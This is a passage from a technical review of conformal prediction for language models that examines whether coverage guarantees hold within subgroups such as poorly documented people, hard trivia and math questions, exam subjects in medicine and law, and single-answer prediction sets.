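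*Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) reports overcoverage and undercoverage separately because a combined figure can hide undercoverage. Liu and Wu could easily do the same by publishing the coverage of each group.

### How much of the error is chance

Another drawback of absolute errors is that chance inflates them. When a group's true coverage is exactly 90%, its measured coverage will sometimes be higher and sometimes lower. These deviations tend to cancel when averaged with their signs, but not when averaged as absolute values. If measured coverage is roughly normally distributed, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error.

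Liu and Wu do not list group sizes, but their rules imply minimum sizes. Each test set has about 1,708 people, so a group that meets their 5% minimum has at least 86. The least-documented group must have at least 171, because the paper lists non-overlapping subgroups of it, each of which must meet the 5% minimum. The table shows the average absolute error that chance alone would produce in a group whose coverage was exactly right.

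| Test people in the group | Share of the test set | Average error from chance at a 90% target | At a 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 5% | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 171 | 10% | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 342 | 20% | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 854 | 50% | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |

These figures apply if the researchers took absolute values in each split before averaging. If they averaged coverage over the ten splits first, the error from chance would be roughly half as large. It would not fall by the full factor of √10 because the splits overlap.

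The largest mean errors are clearly too large to be due to chance. Since nobody belongs to more than 15 of the 77 groups, the average group has at most about 333 test people. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a mean error of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 points at a 90% target and 2.2 to 4.3 points at a 50% target. A mean error of ten points is well above either range.

The quantile regression errors for the least-documented people are also too large to attribute to chance. Even at the minimum group size, coverage averaged over the ten splits has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so errors of 5.6 and 6.6 points are more than four standard errors from zero. The eight-point error for North Americans in that group, who number at least 86 in the test set, is also more than four standard errors from zero. Selecting the most striking of 77 groups could not plausibly explain deviations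 this large. After correction, the remaining errors of 1.7 and 1.2 points are no larger than chance would produce in a group of 171.

The split conformal errors are much less certain. In a group of 86, an average error of three to four points is only about two standard errors from zero. Among 77 groups, three or four would show errors that large by chance even if every group's true coverage were 90%, and the paper lists groups because their errors changed most. The same error in a group of 500 would be convincing. Without the group sizes, readers cannot tell which of these gaps are real.

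The evidence that taking groups into account helps overall is better. With the repair method, the average change among the most improved groups was at least 2.4 times as large as among the least improved groups. With quantile regression, it was nearly four times as large. Random variation alone should have made the two changes about equal.

In a second dataset of only 683 people, the group-aware methods did not improve group coverage. Liu and Wu suggest that the groups were too small, and the size of the test set supports this explanation. It had 137 people, so a group with 5% of them would have about seven, and chance alone would produce an average error of about nine points.

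Other researchers have checked their results for noise. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of hospital patients, divides each group's deviation by its standard error and repeats its comparisons using only groups with at least 500 or 1,000 patients. An experiment in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* shows why a mean absolute error is hard to interpret without such a check. On 1,500 synthetic test points, this error was 1.4 points when coverage was perfect for every input and 1.6 points when true coverage was off by an average of 9.8 points. Chance raised the first figure, and the second was far too low because the groups, formed by clustering the inputs, did not correspond to differences in the one feature that affected coverage. A small average error across 77 groups could likewise hide a large gap among,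 say, medieval scholars or local politicians.

### Confidence in individual claims

The study's evidence about poorly documented people is stronger for individual claims than for whole biographies. In a separate experiment, Liu and Wu tested calibration, which is whether claims with a score of 0.75, for example, were true 75% of the time. This differs from setting a conformal threshold. For both models, the worst-calibrated groups contained people with few Wikidata properties.

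Histogram binning, a simple correction, adjusts each score level to match how often claims at that level are true. The error is the squared difference between score and accuracy, averaged over the score levels. After this correction, the error across all claims was 0.009 for Llama and 0.012 for Mistral, equivalent to typical errors of about 9 and 11 percentage points. In the worst group, it was 0.077 and 0.084, or about 28 and 29 points. A version of the correction that took groups into account reduced the worst-group errors to about 12 and 13 points. Chance matters less here because even a group with 5% of the people has around 2,000 test claims, although claims from the same biography are not independent.

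The abstract of the published version says that standard guarantees "break down" within subgroups, which describes the claim-level results better than the split conformal ones. Poor calibration means that claims about different people can have the same score but different chances of being true, which is a good reason to suspect that a single threshold will produce unequal coverage. But the coverage gap depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each biography, so a 28-point error in claim scores need not produce a gap of similar size.

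## Trivia and mathematics questions sorted by difficulty

Ye and colleagues reported the coverage within each difficulty group, so their results show whether each gap was overcoverage or undercoverage. With one threshold for all questions, coverage was close to its target overall, but 15 to 22 percentage points too low for the hardest trivia questions and about 15 points too low for the hardest fifth of grade-school mathematics problems. They formed these groups from the model's own answers and a second model's ratings of those answers, which tends to expose larger gaps than grouping by labels such as subject or language. Very few studies have measured coverage by human-assigned difficulty.

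### Sampling and rating the answers

The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of open-ended trivia questions, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, wrote up to 20 answers to each question. A verifier then gave each answer a loss between 0 and 1 (lower is better). For the math problems, the verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which has nine times as many parameters as the Llama model.

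Ye and colleagues use the lowest loss among a question's correct answers as their conformity score, which they call the success score. Suppose five answers have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and only those at 0.3 and 0.6 are correct. The success score is 0.3. A threshold of 0.25 would return only the two wrong answers at 0.1 and 0.2, but raising it to 0.35 would add the correct answer at 0.3.

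Protecting a hard group here requires a looser threshold, so that the system also returns answers with poor ratings, whereas in claim filtering it requires a stricter threshold, which leaves less text.

### Questions with no correct answer among the samples

In a synthetic test, Ye and colleagues gave questions with no correct sample a success score of 1, the highest possible loss. With a threshold of 1, such a question would count as a success even though its set contained nothing correct, so they computed coverage in that test from the true labels.

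Because no threshold can really cover such questions, coverage in any group has a ceiling, which is the share of its questions with at least one correct sample. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that all M answers are wrong is

(1 − p)^M.

The chance that 20 independent samples are all wrong is about 1% when each has a 20% chance of being correct, 36% when that chance is 5%, and 82% when it is 1%. A modest number of samples is therefore ample for most questions but far too small for the hardest ones.

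Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, separate the two ways a prediction set can fail:

P(failure) = P(no correct sample) + P(threshold rejects every correct sample, given that there is one) × P(at least one correct sample).

With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, the share of questions with no correct answer among the samples depended heavily on how closely an answer had to resemble the reference answer. With a similarity cutoff of 0.5, the share was 1.1% for five samples and 0.4% for 20. With a cutoff of 0.7, it was 13.5% for five samples and 7.6% for 20. A 95% coverage target is therefore achievable at the lower cutoff but impossible at the higher one, even with 20 samples. These figures are averages over all questions, so the maximum achievable coverage must be lower for hard questions.

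Hu and colleagues point out that some earlier methods avoid the problem by dropping calibration questions that have no correct sample. The resulting guarantee covers only questions that the model can answer within its sampling budget, so it excludes many of the hard questions where a user would most want one.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) calls a question matchable if the reference answer matches one of the sampled answers. If only 40% of questions are matchable, coverage cannot exceed 40%, whatever the target. Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict matchability from the question alone. Averaged over 78 evaluations, coverage was 74% among questions the classifier predicted to be matchable and 65% overall.

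The classifier makes mistakes, and Azizi proves bounds on how much they affect coverage. If a share ρ of the questions predicted to be matchable are not, a threshold calibrated on that group gives coverage between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ within it. With a 90% target and a ρ of 15%, coverage is between 75% and 85%. Predicting which questions are out of reach can make the guarantee more accurate for the rest, but the out-of-reach questions still need more samples, a better model or an admission that the system has no reliable answer.

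### Coverage in the hardest groups

The table gives results for a single threshold and for one that varies with the difficulty measure. TriviaQA had two groups, GSM8K had five of equal size, and the synthetic test had ten of equal size.

| Test | Target | Overall coverage, single threshold | Worst group, single threshold | Worst group, varying threshold | Average answers returned, single and varying |
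|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 76.3% | 1.43 and 1.72 |
| TriviaQA | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 74.6% | 1.08 and 1.32 |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 69.5% | 49.3% | 69.2% | 0.90 and 0.99 |
| TriviaQA | 65% | 64.5% | 43.0% | 63.7% | 0.78 and 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 88.8% | 4.73 and 4.59 |
| Synthetic | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 89.1% | 16.71 and 15.87 |

The synthetic test had 10,000 calibration questions and 10,000 test questions, with 50 candidate answers each. Ye and colleagues made correct answers rarer for harder questions and let the verifier's scores depend on difficulty too. The test therefore confirms that the mechanism can produce a gap as large as 33 points when difficulty varies widely, but it gives little evidence about how often real questions vary that much.

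On GSM8K, the standard deviation across random splits was 6.5 points for the worst group's coverage and 1.4 points for overall coverage. This difference would be consistent with nearly all the failures being in one fifth of the questions, since coverage in that fifth would have to change by about seven points to change overall coverage by 1.4. The gap of 15 points is still more than twice the standard deviation for a single split, and the published figure is an average over several splits.

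At a 90% target, coverage in the worst fifth of GSM8K was only 56.4%, and that fifth contained about nine in ten of all failures. Overall coverage was 90.4%, so if the worst fifth had contained every failure, its coverage would have been 52%. At an 85% target, coverage in the worst fifth was 27.7%.

A simpler rule did much better than the single threshold. It returned the same number of top-rated answers for every question, using the smallest number that met the target on the calibration data. On GSM8K, one answer per question was enough, giving 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The single threshold gave 95.1% and 79.9%, and returned nearly all five sampled answers on average.

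The single threshold must therefore have rejected correct answers that the verifier had rated best for their question. The verifier ranked answers to the same problem well, but its losses were not comparable across problems. A threshold on the raw loss accepted almost every answer to an easy problem and sometimes none to a hard one. Much of the GSM8K gap thus comes from using the raw loss as the score, and a developer could avoid that part by returning the top-rated answer.

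On TriviaQA, returning one answer per question gave 73.4% coverage overall and 55.9% in the hard group. The 70% and 65% targets are below 73.4%, so the single threshold met them by returning no answer to some questions. At the 70% target, it returned an average of 0.90 answers, so at least one question in ten got none. Returning no answer can be better than returning a wrong one, but coverage counts both as failures. The results at 80% and 75% are therefore better evidence of a gap that would matter to someone who wanted answers.

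### How much of the gap a varying threshold closed

The quantile regression method from Gibbs and colleagues sets the varying threshold. On GSM8K, the threshold is a quadratic function of the question's average verifier loss. On TriviaQA, it has one value for the hard group and another for all other questions. The results in the table come from a version set slightly above the target to allow for random variation in the calibration data.

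On TriviaQA, this reduced the gaps from 15–22 points to 0.4–3.7 points and added at most about 0.3 answers per question. Almost all the improvement came from letting the threshold vary. A version fitted to the calibration data without the exact conformal correction reached 76.3%, 74.0%, 68.7% and 63.0% in the worst group, within a point of the corrected version at every target.

The correction mattered more in the synthetic test, where it raised coverage in the worst group from 84.3% to 88.7%, or 89.1% with the slightly stricter target. It also returned fewer answers than the single threshold because it accepted fewer unnecessary answers to easy questions.

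Ye and colleagues also tested a version that lists the accepted answers in the order the model wrote them and drops any that come after the best-rated one. This made the sets smaller but lost some correct answers. At the 80% target on TriviaQA, overall coverage fell to 76.2%, while coverage of the hard group was 65.4%, almost the same as with the single threshold.

Repairs were nearly complete except on GSM8K, where the worst group still had only 88.8% coverage against a target of 95%. The sampling ceiling is a likely reason, because the system was already returning 4.6 of the five sampled answers on average. If about a tenth of the hardest problems had no correct answer among the five, no threshold could have raised coverage much further.

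More samples seem to help only slightly. At a 90% target, using all 20 samples raised coverage in the worst group from 88.5% to 88.8% and the average number of answers returned from 2.3 to 8.0. The same ceiling may explain the remaining gap of 3.7 points on TriviaQA at the 80% target. Ye and colleagues could settle this by publishing the share of each group's questions that have at least one correct sample.

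### What counted as a hard question

For GSM8K, the researchers sorted problems by the average verifier loss of their first five answers and divided them into five equal groups. The success score is also a verifier loss, so if all the answers to a problem have high losses, both the average and the success score are high. Sorting by the average is therefore close to sorting by the conformity score.

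The size of the gap depends heavily on how closely the difficulty ranking matches the conformity score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions fail. If the ranking is unrelated to failure, each fifth of the questions contains about 20 failures and has 90% coverage. If the ranking matches the conformity score exactly, all 100 failures are in the top fifth, and its coverage is 50%. The GSM8K result of 56.4% is much closer to the second case.

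Coverage for groups fixed in advance usually falls in between, since a subject or language includes both easy and hard questions. For example, *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found coverage between 78% and 96% across exam subjects at a 90% target. The difference between 78% and 56.4% is better evidence of how the groups were formed than of whether medicine is safer than arithmetic.

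The GSM8K gap is still real. The system can calculate a question's average loss before anyone knows the correct answer, and a user whose question has a high average loss is less likely to receive a correct answer. But the group of high-loss questions is specific to a particular model and verifier. Nobody could describe it in advance as geometry or problems with many steps, and the same questions might be easy for another model.

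Defining the TriviaQA groups involved more choices. Ye and colleagues ranked the calibration questions by how much the sampled answers varied and, separately, by the highest verifier loss among them. They took the higher of a question's two ranks and called the question hard if that rank was in the top 7.5%. The gap of 15 points at the 80% target therefore applies to about one question in 13. Coverage for the other questions must have been about 81.2%. A broader definition of "hard" would probably have produced a smaller gap across more questions.

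The varying threshold also used the same two groups as the test, so it amounted to a separate threshold for each group. When the researchers kept those groups for the test but based the threshold on a smooth function of answer variety, the worst group reached only 53.2% at the 70% target. A smooth function of the highest loss gave 57.4%. Both are small improvements on the single threshold's 49.3%, compared with 69.2% when the threshold used the test's groups.

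They chose the two-group version because it gave the best overall results they had found. If they compared the options on the test questions, its measured advantage is probably a little too large. Either way, a developer who does not know which groups matter should expect the weaker improvements to be more typical.

### The lowest of several noisy measurements

The size of the downward bias in worst-group coverage depends on how many groups there are and how large they are. If K groups of n test questions all have true coverage c, the expected minimum is roughly

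c − m × √(c(1 − c)/n),

where m is about 1.16 for five groups and 1.54 for ten. Averaging over many random splits does not remove this bias if the researchers take the minimum in each split first.

In the synthetic test, each of the ten groups had 1,000 test questions. If true coverage were 90% in every group, the lowest observed coverage would be around 88.5% by chance. The lowest coverages with the varying thresholds were 88.7% and 89.1%, so these results are not evidence of a remaining gap.

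The published GSM8K percentages are consistent with groups of 132 test questions, the size obtained by splitting half of the dataset's 1,319 test problems into five groups. If true coverage were 95% in every group, the lowest observed coverage among the five would average about 93%. Chance therefore accounts for about two of the six percentage points still missing after correction, and the sampling ceiling and other causes account for about four.

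The bias hardly affects the large gaps under a single threshold. On GSM8K, the other four groups averaged about 99% coverage, so chance rarely changed which group had the lowest. The bias mostly makes good corrections look worse than they are. Researchers can avoid it by publishing coverage for every group, or by choosing the worst group on one set of questions and measuring its coverage on another.

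### Tests with other measures of difficulty

MATH, a collection of competition problems, would allow a cleaner test because people have assigned each problem a difficulty level from 1 to 5. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) used 500 MATH problems but reported coverage only for all levels together. Each of its ten splits had 50 test problems, or about ten per level. At 90% coverage, the standard error for a single level would be nearly ten percentage points, so a breakdown by level would have to combine the splits.

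Results sorted by difficulty would also have to include how often the system abstained. The method draws new answers until one scores highly enough or the system abstains, and it counts an abstention as fully correct. Coverage on the hardest problems could therefore be perfect even if the system gave no useful answers to them.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports results by MATH level, though not for conformal coverage. Its system tries to confirm answers with formal proofs in the proof checker Lean. The average share proved fell from 44% at level 1 to 16% at level 5. When the system found a proof, the best-supported proved answer was always correct at level 1 but only 74% of the time at level 5. The same standard of acceptance was thus less reliable on problems that people considered harder, which would be expected to produce a coverage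 gap.

Another option is to use a different model to identify the hard questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, with 1,172 school science questions from ARC Challenge. Their systems either answered a multiple-choice question or abstained, based on a threshold meant to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%.

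The researchers raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half and counted how often the overall error rate exceeded 10%. The table compares two measures of difficulty, one based on the answering model's own confidence and the other on another model's confidence.

| Answering model | Trials over the limit, own confidence | Trials over the limit, another model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
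| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 39% |

The failures persisted with the more independent measure and became more frequent for two of the three models. Defining difficulty by a model's own confidence can therefore hide problems as well as exaggerate them. In another test, the researchers calibrated Qwen3-4B's threshold on easy questions and applied it to hard ones. When its own confidence defined difficulty, the model abstained on every hard question and so made no errors. It answered some of the hard questions when another model's confidence was used instead, and got 23.3% of those wrong.

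The results differ from those on GSM8K because the two tests count a missing answer differently. With prediction sets, rejecting every answer is a failure, so sorting by the model's scores gathers failures into the hard group. The same sorting can leave the hard group with no errors under selective answering, because an abstention is not an error.

Salem and colleagues also found that a stricter single threshold could do most of what their group-based method's separate thresholds did. In the worst difficulty group, the ordinary single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix of questions. When they tightened it to answer only as many questions as the group-based method, this fell to between 1% and 9%, about the same as for that method. For Qwen3-4B with the original mix, this meant answering 48% of questions instead of 85%. But they needed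 the group-based method's results to know how far to tighten the threshold, so a developer could not set it this way without first running that method.

MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, added little because two of the three models got more than 56% of its questions wrong and ended up answering almost none. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) also used MMLU-Pro, along with TriviaQA, but grouped questions by the size of the prediction set, which again depends on the model's output. Salem and colleagues suggest using the human grade levels in the original release of ARC, which their copy of the data lacked.

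### A next-token test with almost no gap

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) found only small differences in coverage between easy and hard cases. They used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to predict the first token (a word or part of a word) of answers to questions about a given passage. At a 90% target, coverage was 91.3% when the model gave the correct token a probability above 0.5, 89.4% when it was between 0.1 and 0.5, and 88.1% when it was 0.1 or less.

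The three bands contained 847, 624 and 529 test cases. The lowest band is about 1.3 standard errors below the target, so chance could easily explain its shortfall. Kotla and Kotla conclude that their method does not systematically fail for particular types of input.

The bands are unusual because they depend on the correct token, which nobody knows when the system is in use. They are also closely related to the conformity score, so they should have exposed a large gap if there was one. Coverage in the easiest band was surprisingly low, at 91.3%. A token with a probability above 0.5 is always the model's first choice, so a prediction set that starts with the first choice would contain it, and coverage in that band should have been 100%.

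The missing cases result from the published rule, which ranks tokens by probability and includes a token only if the running total, counting that token, is no higher than the threshold. The rule therefore leaves out the top-ranked token when its probability is above the threshold, so the system fails on some of the cases in which the model is correct and most certain.

These failures remove the surplus coverage on easy questions that would normally offset a shortfall on hard ones. If the rule had always kept the first choice and overall coverage had stayed at 90%, the other two bands would have averaged about 83%. Coverage is even across the bands partly because of unnecessary failures on easy questions, so it is weak evidence that a single threshold covers hard questions as well as easy ones.

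Next-token prediction also avoids the limit that sampling puts on coverage, because the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Kotla and Kotla used a reduced vocabulary and checked on separate data that it still contained the correct tokens. A loose enough threshold can therefore cover any case.

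## Exam questions in medicine, law and other subjects

Developers can group exam questions by subject before the model answers anything, unlike difficulty bands, which are built from a model's own scores. Multiple-choice exams also avoid the limit that sampling places on coverage, because the correct answer is always among the options. With one threshold for a whole medical exam, coverage in one subject was about 12 percentage points too low, a shortfall too large to be chance. A more serious problem was that when the system narrowed a question down to one option, that option was correct less often than one would expect from the guarantee. In one setting, it was correct only 71% of the time, against a 90% target. There is almost no direct evidence for legal exams.

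### Subjects with their own thresholds

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. They took the probability that LLaMA-13B, a Meta model from 2023, gave to each of the four option letters and averaged it over ten prompts that differed only in the worked example. Each option's score was one minus its average probability.

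Kumar and colleagues split each subject's questions in half, set a threshold on one half, tested it on the other and repeated this 100 times. At a 90% target, coverage held in all 16 subjects. This was almost inevitable, because each subject had its own threshold and the ordinary marginal guarantee therefore applied to it directly. The experiment did not test whether coverage would hold in each subject with a single threshold for all 16.

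Coverage was 94% in management and computer security, a little higher than it should have been. With at least 50 calibration questions and no tied scores, average coverage should not exceed about 92%. Tied scores or a slightly cautious way of computing the threshold could explain the difference.

The subjects differed instead in the size of their prediction sets. At the 90% target, the average set had 2.4 options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic. A hard subject with its own threshold keeps its coverage, but its larger sets are less useful as answers.

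Later work often kept the same design. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025), for instance, re-split the questions 100 times within each of eight subject categories. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gave coverage for each of five tasks as a whole, the lowest being 89.56%. These figures do not show how coverage varied between subjects within a task.

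Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, argue that coverage can fail even within one subject. On health questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had an average error rate of 10.19%, above the 10% limit, and they take such overshoots as a sign that exchangeability does not hold. Chance is a better explanation, because a random split makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. The error rate had a standard deviation of 2.85 points across the 100 splits, so the average is uncertain by about 0.3 points, more than the overshoot of 0.19.

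### One subject's threshold used on another

Kumar and colleagues also applied thresholds calibrated on one subject to questions from another. A threshold from high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. Deviations from the target coverage were smaller between similar subjects, such as clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology.

The business ethics figure is weak evidence by itself. If both subjects had 100 questions, the minimum in the study, the combined uncertainty from setting and testing the threshold would be about five points. The seven-point shortfall is less than 1.5 times that uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues also picked this pair from 240 as an example of a large disparity.

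Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 16 open models and 10,000 MMLU questions in 17 broader subjects. They tested all 272 ordered pairs of subjects with a coverage target of 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half the pairs.

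The second finding is only weak evidence of large differences between subjects, because about half of the ordered pairs should fall below the target however small those differences are. If subject A needs a lower threshold than subject B, A's threshold undercovers B and B's threshold overcovers A, so each pair of subjects tends to produce one shortfall and one surplus. The pairs far below 90% matter more, because with nearly 600 questions per subject on average, chance would typically move a pair's coverage by less than two points.

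These tests exaggerate what would happen with a pooled threshold. Apart from small-sample effects, a pooled threshold cannot be lower than the lowest of the subjects' separate thresholds, so each subject's coverage is at least as high as its worst result with a threshold borrowed from another subject. Borrowed thresholds are a fair model of cases where users ask about a subject missing from the calibration set.

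Coverage can fall far below the target when a threshold calibrated on one subject is applied to others. Wang and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, allowing a 28% error rate, and applied it to 13 other disciplines. The error rate usually exceeded that limit and reached 83% in mathematics, where coverage was 17% instead of the target 72%. Many of the prediction sets in the other disciplines were empty, so some of these errors came from sets with no answers rather than sets with only wrong answers.

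Both groups reduced the damage without labelled questions from the new subject. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two subjects' questions apart, then gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new subject. Median coverage rose for every model, and the prediction sets grew modestly. Wang and colleagues switched to a score based on how often the model repeated an answer, and had the system decline questions on which the model was unusually uncertain. The error rate in mathematics fell to 15%, but only among the questions the system still answered.

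### Medical subjects under a shared threshold

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an Arabic extension of Llama 2 called Jais-adapted-7B-chat. The English test had 2,816 questions with four options each, and the Arabic test had 4,927 with four to six. Each language was calibrated separately, but all the medical subjects within a language shared one threshold.

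Mariya randomly divided the questions 100 times, each time using a quarter for calibration, half for testing, and the remaining quarter to fit a temperature, a single number that divides the model's log-scores to make overconfident probabilities less extreme. Two models, two languages, three coverage targets, and probabilities before and after this rescaling gave 24 settings. Average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all of them.

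A developer who calibrates only once can expect more variation. When Mariya repeated the procedure on resampled questions with a 90% target, 95% of the results for Qwen in English fell between 86.0% and 93.5%.

Coverage varied more between subjects. For Qwen with rescaled probabilities and a 90% target, it ranged from 81.2% (Microbiology, 74 questions) to 96% across English subjects with at least 30 questions, and from 78.3% (Surgery, 128 questions) to 96% across Arabic subjects.

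If true coverage were 90% in both subjects, the standard errors would be about 3.5 points for Microbiology and 2.7 for Surgery. The shortfalls of 8.8 and 11.7 points are about 2.5 and 4.4 standard errors. Each is the largest shortfall in its language, so these multiples overstate the strength of the evidence.

Most of the evidence for undercoverage in Microbiology disappears after allowing for the number of subjects compared. If true coverage were 90%, a subject with 74 questions would have at least 14 failures about 1.4% of the time. Among 20 such subjects, at least one would have that many failures about a quarter of the time.

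Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Surgery shortfall. If true coverage met the target, the probability of at least 28 failures in 128 questions would be about 0.006%, and the probability of a result this extreme in at least one of the Arabic benchmark's 19 specialties would be about one in 1,000. The size of the gap is less certain. The measured coverage of 78.3% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so true gaps from about 5 to 19 points are plausible, and the lower part of that range is more likely because Surgery was singled out for its large gap. Mariya calls the subject figures exploratory.

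The English test had 249 surgery questions, and coverage on them was at least 81.2%, the figure for Microbiology, which had the lowest coverage of any subject on that test. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that surgery in general is undercovered. The two tests also come from different exams and differ in difficulty, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of language.

Surgery made up only 2.6% of the Arabic questions, so its shortfall lowered overall coverage by 0.3 points. A separate threshold for surgery would restore its average coverage, but the quarter of the data set aside for calibration contains only about 32 surgery questions. With so few, coverage would vary from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about five points.

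### When the system returns a single answer

A prediction set that lists every option gives the user no information, and a set of two or three shows that the model is unsure. A set with one option looks like an answer, and a user who knows about the 90% guarantee will probably assume that it has a 90% chance of being correct.

The guarantee does not apply separately to sets of each size. For Qwen in English, one-option sets were correct 83.8% of the time with raw probabilities and 86.7% with rescaled ones. In Arabic, the figures were 70.8% and 78.1%. Sets that listed every option always contained the correct answer.

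The table shows how these results average out to about 90%. The figures for the intermediate sets and in the last column are approximate values derived from the published shares and coverage.

| Qwen, 90% target | One-option sets: share of questions | One-option sets: correct | Intermediate sets: share | Intermediate sets: coverage | Sets with every option: share | Coverage when the set excludes at least one option |
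|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, raw | 30.3% | 83.8% | 36.6% | 87% | 33.1% | 86% |
| English, rescaled | 23.4% | 86.7% | 52.0% | 88% | 24.6% | 87% |
| Arabic, raw | 13.0% | 70.8% | 35.3% | 83% | 51.7% | 80% |
| Arabic, rescaled | 4.9% | 78.1% | 55.5% | 84% | 39.6% | 84% |

For every 1,000 Arabic questions, the system using raw probabilities returns all the options for 517, which produces no errors. It returns one option for 130 and gets 38 of them wrong. The other 353 get intermediate sets, about 60 of which omit the correct answer. The total of 98 errors is slightly better than the target, even though nearly three in ten single answers are wrong.

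The same thing happens whenever a system lists every option for a large share of questions. If that share is a and overall coverage is exactly 1 − α, coverage on the remaining questions is

(1 − α − a)/(1 − a).

At a 90% target, coverage among the sets that rule out at least one option is about 87% if a quarter of all sets list every option, and 80% if half do. For Jais in Arabic with rescaled probabilities, two thirds of the sets listed every option, so coverage among the rest was about 70%. The average Jais set contained 89% of the options, while picking options at random would have required 90% of them to reach the same overall coverage.

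Chance cannot explain the largest of these gaps, the 19 points for Arabic with raw probabilities. Even if that figure came from one test half, it would rest on about 320 one-option sets, and the gap would be more than seven times the standard error of 2.5 points. The 3.3-point gap for English with rescaled probabilities is less certain, at just under two standard errors on the same assumption. Selection is also less of a concern here than with subjects, because there are only a few set sizes to compare.

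Kumar and colleagues had found a much more reassuring pattern. In most of their subjects, LLaMA-13B's one-option sets were correct close to 90% of the time. But some of those figures must rest on very few questions. In formal logic, for example, each question had four options and the average set size was 3.7, so at most five in every 50 test questions can have had a one-option set.

LLaMA-13B's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. The average difference between the two was 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the subject. Qwen's was 39 points in English and 49 in Arabic before rescaling. Qwen gave one option a probability above 99% on more than half of the Arabic questions, and was right on only 52% of those.

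Better probabilities help but do not solve the problem. Rescaling Qwen's probabilities cut their average error in Arabic to 3.5 points, but its one-option sets were still correct only 78.1% of the time, because the procedure returns a single option whenever all the others fall below the cutoff, regardless of how likely that option is. Suppose the cutoff is 15%. If three of the four options have 14% each, the set contains only the fourth, which has 58%. Even if these probabilities were perfectly accurate, that answer would be wrong 42% of the time.

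The choice of target also matters. Wang and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the same English medical benchmark with a target of only 66%. One-option sets had 65.7% coverage, close to the target, while two-option sets had 72.0%. A target this low rarely requires extra options, so most sets contain only one, and the coverage of those sets cannot be far from the overall figure. One-option sets do not always have the lowest coverage. On clinical knowledge questions with a 70% target, Vicuna-7B's one-option sets had 67.7% coverage and its two-option sets had 61.9%.

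A developer could set a separate, stricter rule for single answers, but only if the model's confidence identifies enough questions that it is likely to get right. Qwen's did in English, where it got 9.8% wrong when it answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident. In Arabic, the error rate on the most confident 20% was 35.4%, so a 90% guarantee for single answers would have excluded the great majority of questions.

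### Legal questions

Researchers often mention law as a field where reliable guarantees matter, but they have rarely measured coverage on legal exam questions. Kumar and colleagues included no legal subjects among their 16. Lin and colleagues included law among their 17 MMLU subjects and tested the threshold from each subject on every other subject. Law is the source of the threshold in 16 of the 272 resulting pairs and the test subject in another 16, but Lin and colleagues plot all the pairs together. MMLU-Pro also contains law questions, but Wang and colleagues single out mathematics when they discuss borrowed thresholds.

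The closest direct evidence concerns court decisions. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to predict from the facts of each case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The models scored each paragraph, and a statistical procedure combined the scores into a prediction for the case. At a 90% target, coverage was 91.3% with Claude and 92.1% with GPT-5.5.

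These figures are weak evidence about whether a general-purpose guarantee would hold for legal questions. They are averages over 200 cases from one court, with a standard error of about two percentage points. Each case had only two possible outcomes, so a prediction set that included both was always right. Saka also calibrated a separate threshold for each outcome, which guarantees coverage for each outcome but not for any particular area of law.

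The claim that a pooled guarantee would undercover legal exam questions is therefore an inference. It is true only if legal questions need a higher threshold than the rest of the mix, and whether they do could vary by model.

Someone could easily check this for older open models, because the MMLU questions and the 16 models' scores that Lin and colleagues used are public. They would only need to compute a pooled threshold and count how many law questions it covers.

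## Long answers to medical and other expert questions

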